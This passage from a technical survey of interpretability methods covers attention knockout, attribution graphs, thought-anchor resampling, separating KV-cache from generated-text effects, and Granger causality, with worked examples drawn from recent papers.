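| Position 2 reading position 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Blocking either half of the relay should remove the same 0.2. But with rescaled weights, blocking the second half removes only 0.1, because position 3 now gives position 1 a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Keeping the other weights at their original values avoids this error but makes the head's output smaller than usual, which can itself disturb the model.

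The size of the shift depends on how much attention the blocked positions normally receive. In six models, Zhou and colleagues found that between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention went to itself and the first token of the text, so they blocked attention to every position except these two. Heads often attend to the first token by default when they have nothing to retrieve, so leaving it unblocked keeps a blocked head in a fairly normal state.

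Blocking attention can also improve a model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of negated prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. Those layers had been carrying information that favoured the wrong answer.

#### Mental arithmetic through two layers

In the best case so far, knockout reduced millions of possible routes to two. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answers prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" in a single token. They restricted the model in three steps:

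1. They prevented the numbers from influencing other positions in the first 15 layers. To do this, they replaced each token's state after those layers with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere.
2. In the remaining layers, they let only the last token read other positions.
3. They then limited this reading to two layers, numbered 15 and 16 when counting from zero.

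All tokens could still attend to the first token of the text, because removing that attention ruined the model's performance.

The restricted model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. The first number is eight positions before the last token, so without the restrictions there would be about 61.5 million routes between them, counting one head per layer. The restrictions leave two, since the last token can read the number in either of two layers. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in those layers still left 95.5% accuracy. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

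This suggests that the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and store the sum. The early states only have to supply the numbers, and the last token can do the calculation.

The result depends strongly on how the prompt presents the problem. The table gives the share of correct answers that the restricted model kept when adding two numbers.

| Form of the problem | Correct answers kept |
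|---|---|
| Symbols, as in "A + B =" | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% |
| Python program | 0.1% |

The model evidently needs some earlier processing or transfer for word problems and programs, which the restrictions remove. Older models also needed more layers of transfer. Pythia 6.9B kept 62% of its correct additions with seven layers, and GPT-J 6B kept 65% with eight.

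Even when one set of routes is enough for a task, the full model may also use others. Mamidanna and colleagues tested this in the otherwise unchanged model by blocking the last token's attention to all positions except itself and the first token, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task, and blocking layer 16 affected all but two. Blocking layer 13 also affected some subtractions, including one that the restricted model could do without any transfer at that layer, so the full model seems to use routes that it doesn't need.

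The result also depended on how the early layers were isolated. When each token could attend only to itself and the first token, instead of having averages inserted, the restricted model got none of the answers right. A knockout that destroys performance may therefore have removed general preparation for the task rather than the route that carries the numbers.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout estimates influence over all routes from the attention weights of a single run. For each layer, researchers average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A, then mix it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream:

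M = ½(I + A).

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the bottom layer to the top. In the product, the entry for target t and source s is the share of t that rollout traces to s. The product includes every relay, so in the three-position example rollout gives the direct and relayed routes the correct ratio of 1 to 2.

Rollout treats the attention weights as fixed and ignores almost everything else, including the MLPs and the matrices that transform what heads read. Its terms are never negative, so it can't detect cancellation. In the version of the example where the relay contributes −0.1 and cancels the direct 0.1, rollout would still assign influence to position 1. Averaging the heads adds another error, because a head that writes a large vector counts the same as one that writes almost nothing.

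Ferrando and colleagues describe ways to correct for vector size within a layer. One weights each position by the length of the vector the head takes from it, and another by how close that vector is to the head's full output. These are better measures of what a layer mixes together, but they don't measure what would happen if the source changed.

Chowdhury's calculation for untrained models with a residual stream is essentially rollout with attention spread evenly over all available positions, so rollout has the same bias towards early tokens.

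*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead adds up the signed contributions of all paths from an input token to the output. It tests these totals by removing tokens in order of importance and measuring how quickly the correct answer loses probability. This test can confirm that a token matters, but two methods that trace different routes from that token to the output could do equally well on it.

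### Scoring connections at each position

Path patching and knockout need a separate run for each connection or group of connections. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Researchers usually use it to find a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task. Most versions add up a connection's scores over all token positions, which removes information about lag.

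Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, keep the positions separate. For an attention head at a target position, they score the value and key at every earlier position, and the query at the target. They replace one of these vectors, hold the others at their original values, and recompute the head's output exactly. If z is the original output, z* the new one and M the final measure, the score is

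(z* − z) · ∇M,

where ∇M is the gradient with respect to the head's output. As in AtP*, this handles saturated attention in that head but leaves a straight-line estimate for the rest of the network.

Adding the scores of connections along the same route counts the same effect more than once. In the three-position example, the direct connection scores 0.1, and each half of the relay scores 0.2. Adding all three gives 0.5, but the total effect is 0.3. Adding only the connections that leave the source, or only those that arrive at the target, gives the correct total.

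Haklay and colleagues measured how much information is lost when scores are summed over positions. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, they ranked connections once by adding absolute scores and once by first letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their connections, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking was repeated on different subsets of the data. Summing can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position, which changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

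*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much signed scores cancel when summed over positions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same five-token sequence earlier in the text. Summing removed 7% to 13% of the scores' total absolute size. The original and changed prompts differed only in their last five tokens, so scores could cancel at only a few positions. The loss could be greater in texts that differ at more positions.

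That experiment also shows that attribution can miss a source completely. The model had to read the token 15 positions before the prediction to copy it, but that token was the same in both prompts, so its score was exactly zero. The scores at all 17 positions before the repeated sequence were also exactly zero.

The same source also appears at different lags in different texts. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each text into spans by role, add the scores of the tokens within each span, and average over texts. In sentences about how long an event lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. For delayed effects, this can reveal a connection between two roles that averaging at each lag would hide. But scores can still cancel within a span, and the result no longer gives the exact lag.

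On a task where GPT-2 small had to complete a year so that it fell after a given starting year, position-aware circuits performed about as well as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer connections.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces influence between features rather than between whole states. To build an attribution graph for a given prompt, it replaces the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues applied to rhyming, and adds an error term that restores the original outputs. It also freezes the attention weights and the normalization scaling factors. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

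The contribution of source feature s to target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source feature's activity. The weight w(s→t) adds up all routes between the two features that use only attention heads and the residual stream. If one head copies information to a relay position and a later head reads it there, this route can be part of a single connection in the graph. An arrow between features at two positions is therefore not necessarily a direct effect.

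The graphs show some routes clearly. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters in the right places. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

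Freezing attention hides any effect a state has on where later heads read, so a state with only this kind of effect contributes nothing in the graph. Researchers can measure the hidden effect by patching the source with and without frozen attention, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did. This effect matters most in tasks that depend on finding the right position.

One such task is completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that name.

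### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part by breaking down attention scores. Before the scores become weights, the score for a pair of positions is a product of the two states and a learned matrix W. If the state at the later position is a sum of features xᵢ and the state at the earlier one is a sum of features yⱼ, the score is

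Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢᵀ W yⱼ,

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the full score.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the first "Sally", but only in the input these heads used to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Freezing attention would have hidden this delayed effect of the feature.

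They had to change between about 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suggest that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts attending to it. Knocking out a few heads can therefore understate how much the model relies on a connection, just as self-repair can hide the effect of removing a component.

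The method explains a position's score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other position has a score of 0, but 12% if the other has a score of 5. A head may therefore attend to a position because some feature lowered the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect these negative terms by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

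They also wanted to know which attention heads carried each connection. The number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only from one layer to the next. Each connection then involves at most one attention step. However, contributions through MLPs are no longer exactly linear, so the measured contributions may hold only for small changes to that prompt.

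In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use their method, ACC++, to look for low-dimensional parts of the states that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs one forward pass and doesn't require patching or training a replacement for part of the model.

#### Revising an ambiguous word

Where heads attend is also central to how models interpret a word whose meaning becomes clear only later. A sentence that begins "This key" may turn out to be about a door or new possibilities. Causal masking prevents later words from changing the state at "key", so the model can revise its interpretation only at later positions.

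In *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma models on 4,090 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair begin with the same words, including an ambiguous one, but one ending makes that word literal and the other makes it metaphorical. For each attention head, the researchers multiplied the ambiguous word's value vector by the attention it received from the later words. The resulting vectors differed most between literal and metaphorical sentences in layers 10 to 22.

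They describe this as later tokens retrieving different information from the ambiguous word. But the word's value vector is identical in both sentences, because the text up to that point is the same, so a single head can only read more or less of that vector. The information combined across heads can still change if the later words shift attention from one head to another. The difference therefore comes entirely from where and how strongly the heads attend. The distance measure they used also grows with the length of the vectors, which may account for some of the peak in the middle layers.

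To test for a causal effect, Zeng and colleagues added a vector to the state of the ambiguous word and let the model continue the sentence. Pushing "This is the key" towards the literal meaning led to a continuation about an old filing cabinet, while pushing it towards the metaphorical meaning led to one about moving forward with confidence. The share of literal and metaphorical continuations changed with the strength of the push.

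This shows that the word's state has a total effect on later text, but not that the effect travels through the middle-layer heads. The changed state could have acted through other heads, relay positions, or the first new words the model generated. Adding the same vector while blocking the middle-layer heads would test whether the effect depends on them.

### Several routes that can replace each other

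When several positions hold copies of the source's information, blocking one connection at a time can miss a route, just as patching one position at a time can miss a copy. At a lag of 100, there are 99 possible relay positions and 4,851 pairs of them, and some information may have more than two copies.

Researchers can isolate the direct route without finding the relays. They block every position between the source and the target from attending to the source, but still let the target attend to it. Any remaining effect must have arrived directly. The same kind of block can cover a whole sentence instead of a single position.

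Trained models can contain alternative routes. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths in GPT-2 when tracing the indirect-object task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using tokens grouped by frequency and repeating each extraction three times. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections common to all frequency groups made up only 15.4% of an average circuit. But circuits from one group generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

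Finding different routes in two analyses is weak evidence that the model works differently in the two cases, because the search may have kept one of several connections that could have the same effect.

Some circuit tests can also make a proposed route look better than it is, because they keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing a claim about a particular route requires keeping only the connections on that route.

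### What pruning discards

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of connections, so researchers remove the weak ones, but this pruning can also remove most of a delayed effect. Suppose that at a lag of 100 the direct route contributes 0.02, and each of the 99 relay positions passes on 0.005. The relays carry 0.495, or about 96% of the total. A threshold of 0.01 removes all of them and leaves only the direct route, which makes the effect look small and direct.

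With their usual settings, Ameisen and colleagues reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and lose 20% of the explained behaviour. The 20% is for the output as a whole. The loss could be much greater for a distant source whose influence is spread over many relays, so the share that remains should be measured separately at each lag.

Keeping the connections with the highest individual scores can also break a route, because pruning may leave the first half of a relay but remove the second, which makes the relay useless. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this approach with ACDC, which removes connections step by step and checks the effect on the output. With the same number of connections, keeping the highest-scoring ones preserved only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Those models needed three to five times as many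 high-scoring connections to recover half the original accuracy.

Errors in the scores matter most near the cut-off. In an example from Zhang and Wang, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A circuit limited to the top 20 heads would have left it out. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

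What seems safe to discard depends on the output measure. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its probabilities for the most likely tokens. A pruned graph may therefore reproduce the model's top prediction and still miss routes that affect less likely tokens. Lag profiles based on KL divergence include those tokens, so a graph that only explains the top prediction may not account for the profile.

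When attention is frozen and the remaining calculation is linear, researchers can find the exact combined effect of the discarded routes by subtracting the effects of the retained routes from the total effect. They can then report it as a single remainder at each lag, even if there are too many discarded routes to list.

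## Effects that pass through generated text

If a researcher changes an internal state partway through a model's reasoning in free generation and the final answer changes, the effect may have passed through the KV cache, the generated text, or both. The route matters for oversight because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can see only what passes through the text.

### Separating the cache from the text

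A researcher can separate the two channels by running the model with each combination of the two versions of the source state and the two versions of the text. The outcome might be the probability that the model then gives a particular answer. The table shows invented probabilities for the four runs.

| Run | Source state | Text after the source | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | Original | 0.80 |
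| Cache only | Changed | Original, forced | 0.70 |
| Text only | Original | Sampled after the change, forced | 0.50 |
| Full | Changed | Sampled after the change | 0.20 |

In the cache-only run, the researcher changes the state but forces the original tokens, so the change can act only through cached keys and values. In the text-only run, the unchanged model reads the tokens that the changed model sampled. The cache effect is −0.10, the text effect is −0.30 and the full effect is −0.60. The remainder is the interaction:

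−0.60 − (−0.10) − (−0.30) = −0.20.

The new words and the new state interact when they have an effect together that they don't have separately. Suppose an early state holds the number 0, and changing it to 7 makes the model write "add the stored number" instead of "ignore the stored number". With the new state and the original words, the model ignores the 7. With the original state and the new words, it adds 0. The total changes only when both the state and the words change, so the whole effect is interaction.

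The two texts can differ in length, so comparing them position by position makes no sense. Adding the same question to the end of each and measuring the answer works better. Both texts should stop before the model states its answer, because otherwise the model will just copy it in the text-only run. If the changed model would almost never have written the original tokens, forcing them puts it in a situation it wouldn't normally reach.

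A source in the last layer provides a test of the code. In a standard transformer, it can't affect later positions through the cache, so the cache effect and the interaction must both be zero.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the cache-only run. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a terse nurse, then replaced its cached keys and values with those from a run in which it answered as an anxious programming student. In the main experiment, the model generated its own reply in the student run, so the new cache also reflected different words. In a control, both runs processed the same tokens except for the persona instructions.

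The researchers scored the state at layer 28 by its distance from the nurse's average state minus its distance from the student's. A positive score means the state was closer to the student's average.

| Layers replaced | Different texts | Same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 2.42 |
| All | 3.96 | 2.83 |

For the middle layers, the score was almost as high when the tokens were identical, so differences in wording explain little of it. But the model sampled the shared tokens with the replacement already in place. The text itself may have sounded like the student, and the state at layer 28 could have reflected that wording. Forcing the model to produce the nurse's original reply would rule this out. The experiment also used only one pair of personas, one user message and ten samples per condition.

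In the same study, Sun and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at layer 24 or 28 while the model generated text. In their main tests, the state at that layer moved back by 98% to 100% of the added amount at the next token. This probably isn't evidence about persistence. They describe it as the model restoring its state, but the reachability rule predicts it without any restoring process, since only the sampled token could have carried the change back to the same layer.

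### Why continuations diverge

A small change in an internal state can lead to a completely different text. Suppose the change gives each new token a 1% chance of differing from the token in the unmodified run, even when both runs use the same random numbers. The chance that the texts still match after 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. Once one token differs, the runs have different inputs, which makes further differences more likely. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but a tiny change can still alter which token is chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities.

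*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Two sentences sampled at the same point in its reasoning began "Let me try converting the". The one that continued with "number to decimal first" led to the right answer, while the one that continued with "first few digits to binary" led to a wrong answer.

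The model sometimes reaches different answers from the same text, so two samples can't show that this choice of words decided the answer. Researchers need to sample many continuations with and without the change and compare how often each answer appears. If the model is right about half the time, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 100 samples per condition, and still about 4 points with 1,000.

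How much the texts differ is a poor measure of the effect, because two continuations can reach the same answer through entirely different calculations.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues looked for "thought anchors", the sentences in a model's reasoning that most influence what follows. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

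An older method measures a sentence's importance by forcing the model to answer just before and just after the sentence, then comparing the answers. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. But an earlier plan might have led the model to make the same calculation even without that particular sentence. The plan then looks unimportant because a model forced to answer right after it hasn't yet done the calculation.

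Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue to the end. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence, so that the model wrote a new one in its place, and 100 that kept the original. New sentences often meant much the same as the old one, so they used a separate language model to compare meanings and kept only those with a similarity below 0.8, the median. The sentence's importance is then

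KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence).

By this measure, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. In the binary-digits problem, the model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). The model's chance of eventually being right fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately did not reveal this sentence's importance.

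Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on a later one. The researchers compared how often a sentence similar in meaning to the later one appeared anywhere in the continuation, with and without the earlier sentence. This avoids matching positions in texts of different lengths. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a sentence about starting with the 4s by 0.39. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22.

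Resampling changes the text but not the model, so it measures how changing a sentence affects the text after it. It doesn't show which earlier state made the model write the original sentence. To trace an early state's effect through the text, researchers would also have to change that state and measure how often the sentence changes.

### Heads that attend back to a few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. They then calculated the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values stand out. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

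A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so this behaviour is fairly consistent. The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work.

Removing receiver heads did more damage than removing other heads from the same layers, but only when the researchers removed a large share of the model's 1,920 heads.

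| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct errors, which would explain why it can tolerate the loss of so many attention heads. The test measured final answers in free generation, so it doesn't separate damage to the cache channel from damage to the text.

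Receiver heads may also reflect the text more than the reasoning of the model that wrote it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) had two models read the same 128 solutions and ranked the sentences by attention from each model's own receiver heads. The models were the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had written the solutions and Llama 3.2 3B. Their rankings of sentences in mathematics solutions correlated at 0.70 before Llama was trained on the solutions, and training raised this only to 0.78.

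### Blocking attention to a sentence

The third measure in *Thought Anchors* keeps the text fixed. Bogdan and colleagues applied attention knockout to a whole sentence, blocking all later tokens from attending to it in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The blocking has to start as soon as the sentence ends, because blocking attention later leaves in place anything that other positions have already computed from the blocked passage (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026).

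In the binary-digits problem, sentence 12 questioned the answer of 20 and mentioned leading zeros. Blocking sentence 12 had one of its clearest effects 54 sentences later, on sentence 66, where the model explained the error by saying that leading zeros don't count. Because the text was forced, this delayed effect must have travelled through internal states.

Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as a direct effect, in contrast to the total effect measured by resampling. It is direct in that no influence passes through newly generated text. But the block also stops every position between the two sentences from attending to the source, so it measures the total effect through the cache, including influence relayed by those positions. Isolating the direct part would require blocking attention to sentence 12 only from the tokens of sentence 66.

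Forced text can also make a sentence look less important than it was. If later sentences repeat its result, the model can get the result from them, even though it would never have generated them without the original sentence.

### How far the three measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the rankings that the three measures produced within each solution.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
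|---|---|---|
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement was consistent but weak. Resampling correlated positively with blocked attention in 19 of the 20 solutions and with receiver heads in 18. The researchers consider the agreement between resampling and blocked attention substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so none of these measures can replace another.

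The weak agreement between resampling and blocked attention could come from noise or from a real difference between effects through the text and effects through the cache. Repeating the resampling with new continuations would help to distinguish these explanations. If the resampling results agreed strongly with each other but still weakly with those from blocked attention, a real difference would be more likely.

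Bogdan and colleagues name several limits of their study. A later sentence may have more than one sufficient cause. If the model would recheck its answer with or without a sentence expressing doubt, resampling that sentence shows no effect, even though it may have prompted the recheck in the original run. The study also didn't formally examine how models correct errors. Some importance scores are unreliable because few resampled sentences, sometimes fewer than ten, differed enough in meaning from the original.

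A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score. Later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises the scores. Leaving out the nearest sentences only partly corrects for this. Blocking attention gives the model unnatural inputs, because it never normally processes a text with one sentence hidden from everything after it.

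The resampling results were similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where plans and doubts again mattered most. The researchers didn't repeat the blocking experiment on that model.

### Patching heads along a chain of thought

Sentence-level methods don't show which internal states carry the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tested individual attention heads at every token of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, using Qwen2.5 0.5B and 32 short arithmetic word problems. The example in the prompt led the model to reason step by step in one run and to answer immediately in the other.

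For each head and each token of the reasoning, they copied the head's output into the immediate-answer run at the position just after "The answer is". They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how close the resulting prediction was to the one made after step-by-step reasoning. This is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69.

Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect. So the researchers grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns or numbers, picked the three best heads for each group, and inserted all of them together.

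| Values inserted | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.387 |
| From reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 |
| From reasoning about a different problem | 0.259 |
| Random | 0.402 |

Reasoning about a different problem produced 88% of the reduction in divergence. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on the numbers in the problem, and may have come from general features such as the expected form of the answer. A second measure, the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor, depended more on the problem. The patches recovered 18% of the difference between the two runs with the same problem and 10% with a different one.

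Dura and colleagues also chose the heads for each problem by how well they worked on it, then tested them together on the same problem, which favours the selected heads. The random condition used a similar selection step, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but testing on new problems would give a fairer estimate of how large the improvement is.

The method moves a state to a new position, which is the larger difficulty for measuring delayed effects. A head's output from the middle of the reasoning may be useful when inserted at the answer, even if the model never carries it there. To measure the head's delayed effect, researchers would need to change its output at its original position, keep the rest of the reasoning text fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

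Dura and colleagues came closer to this by setting the selected heads to zero while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% when they removed the same number of random heads. But removing heads chosen for their response to random values also lowered accuracy to 12.5%, only four more problems solved than with the selected heads removed. The model was generating text freely in this test, and it sometimes failed because it left out the final answer phrase or mixed in details from the example. The fall in accuracy therefore combines cache effects, text effects and general damage to the model's writing.

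### Tracing attention from question to answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method for finding the tokens that carry information from a question to its answer. FlowTracer treats each token as a node in a network. The connection from token i to a later token k has weight W(i, k), the attention from k to i averaged over heads and layers.

Much of this attention leads to tokens that have little influence on the answer. FlowTracer therefore works backwards from the answer and gives each token a score h for how strongly it connects to the answer over all routes:

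h(i) = Σ W(i, k) h(k), summed over all later tokens k.

It then replaces each weight with

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) h(k) / h(i),

so that the weights leaving each token add up to 1. Suppose a token has a connection of 0.3 to token A and 0.1 to token B, but A has a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.09, so FlowTracer sends 25% of the flow to A and 75% to B. Starting with an equal share at every question token, it follows the flow forward and ranks tokens by how much passes through them.

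In Qwen3 4B, the highest-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols such as variable names. To test the ranking, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model regenerate the text.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
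| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly identifies tokens that affect the model's output, but this doesn't confirm the routes by which they do so. High-flow tokens may receive more attention, so blocking them would be more disruptive regardless of the information they carry. Comparing them with low-flow tokens that receive equal attention would test this. Regenerating the text also lets the block act through both the cache and the generated text. Running the same test on forced text would show how much of the change came through the cache.

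FlowTracer shares the weaknesses of attention rollout, since it ignores what the heads transmit and can't detect cancellation. It also averages over layers, which discards the layer in which each attention step happens. It can therefore count a route that uses attention in layer 30 and then in layer 5, which the reachability rule excludes within forced text, or a route with more steps than the model has layers. Such routes are possible through newly written tokens, but attention weights don't measure how much a state influenced the choice of a token.

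## Lagged-causality estimators in neuroscience and time-series analysis

Researchers can rerun a transformer with one state changed, but they can't do this with a brain or an economy. Neuroscientists can stimulate some neurons, but much of their data comes from observation alone. Researchers use lagged-causality estimators to look for influence in such data by testing whether one signal's past values help predict another signal.

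The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed this idea in 1956, and the economist Clive Granger turned it into a practical test in 1969.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

To test whether a signal x Granger-causes a signal y, a researcher fits two linear models that predict the current value of y. The restricted model uses only the past of y, while the full model also uses the past of x. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the standard measure:

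F = ln(error variance of the restricted model / error variance of the full model).

If the past of x adds nothing, F is 0. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures uncertainty instead of prediction error. With H for entropy, it is

T = H(yₜ | past of y) − H(yₜ | past of y and past of x).

This difference is the conditional mutual information between yₜ and the past of x, given the past of y. It doesn't assume a linear model, so it can detect an influence that leaves the average of y unchanged, such as one that affects only how much y fluctuates.

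For Gaussian signals, the two measures carry the same information. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Subtracting one entropy from the other removes the constant and leaves half the logarithm of the variance ratio, so

F = 2T.

Barnett and colleagues proved this for signals with any number of dimensions. For other signals, a nonzero F still implies a nonzero T, but T can be positive when F is zero.

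Transfer entropy is much harder to estimate if the signals are not Gaussian. Dividing the data into bins and counting often fails to converge on the right value. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) instead trains two transformers, one with access to past values of x and one without, and subtracts the results. Its definition of transfer entropy also includes the present value of x, so the estimate can count a disturbance that reaches both signals at the same moment. Values from different studies are comparable only if the studies all include the present value of x or all exclude it.

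### An influence with a lag of three

Suppose that y follows the rule

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.8xₜ₋₃ + eₜ,

where x and the noise e are independent Gaussian signals with variance 1, and neither depends on its own past. The full model knows yₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₃, so its only error is eₜ, with variance 1. The restricted model can't predict xₜ₋₃ either, so its error variance is 0.8² + 1 = 1.64. Granger causality is ln 1.64 = 0.495, and transfer entropy is half of that, 0.247 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

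With only two lags, the full model uses xₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₂, which have not yet affected y. The error variance stays at 1.64 and F is exactly zero, however long the recording is. If x changed slowly, xₜ₋₂ would resemble xₜ₋₃, and the same model would show an influence, but at the wrong lag.

Allowing many lags also inflates the estimate of F. In a finite recording, every extra coefficient reduces the error a little by chance, so the estimate is positive even when x has no influence. In long recordings with no such influence, the estimate averages roughly the number of added coefficients divided by the number of observations. With 100 lags and 1,000 observations, that is about 0.1, a fifth of the true value in this example. Barnett and colleagues note that the distribution of these chance values is known for Granger causality, which makes significance testing simple. They knew of no such general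 result for transfer entropy.

### Shared causes and conditioning

Two signals can also predict each other because a third signal drives both. Suppose that an unrecorded signal z reaches x after one step and y after three:

xₜ = zₜ₋₁ + noise, and yₜ = zₜ₋₃ + noise,

with all variances equal to 1. Both xₜ₋₂ and yₜ then contain zₜ₋₃. Adding the past of x to the model lowers the error variance for y from 2 to 1.5, so F is ln(2/1.5) = 0.288. Yet changing x would do nothing to y. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives this kind of case as a reason not to equate Granger causality with true causality.

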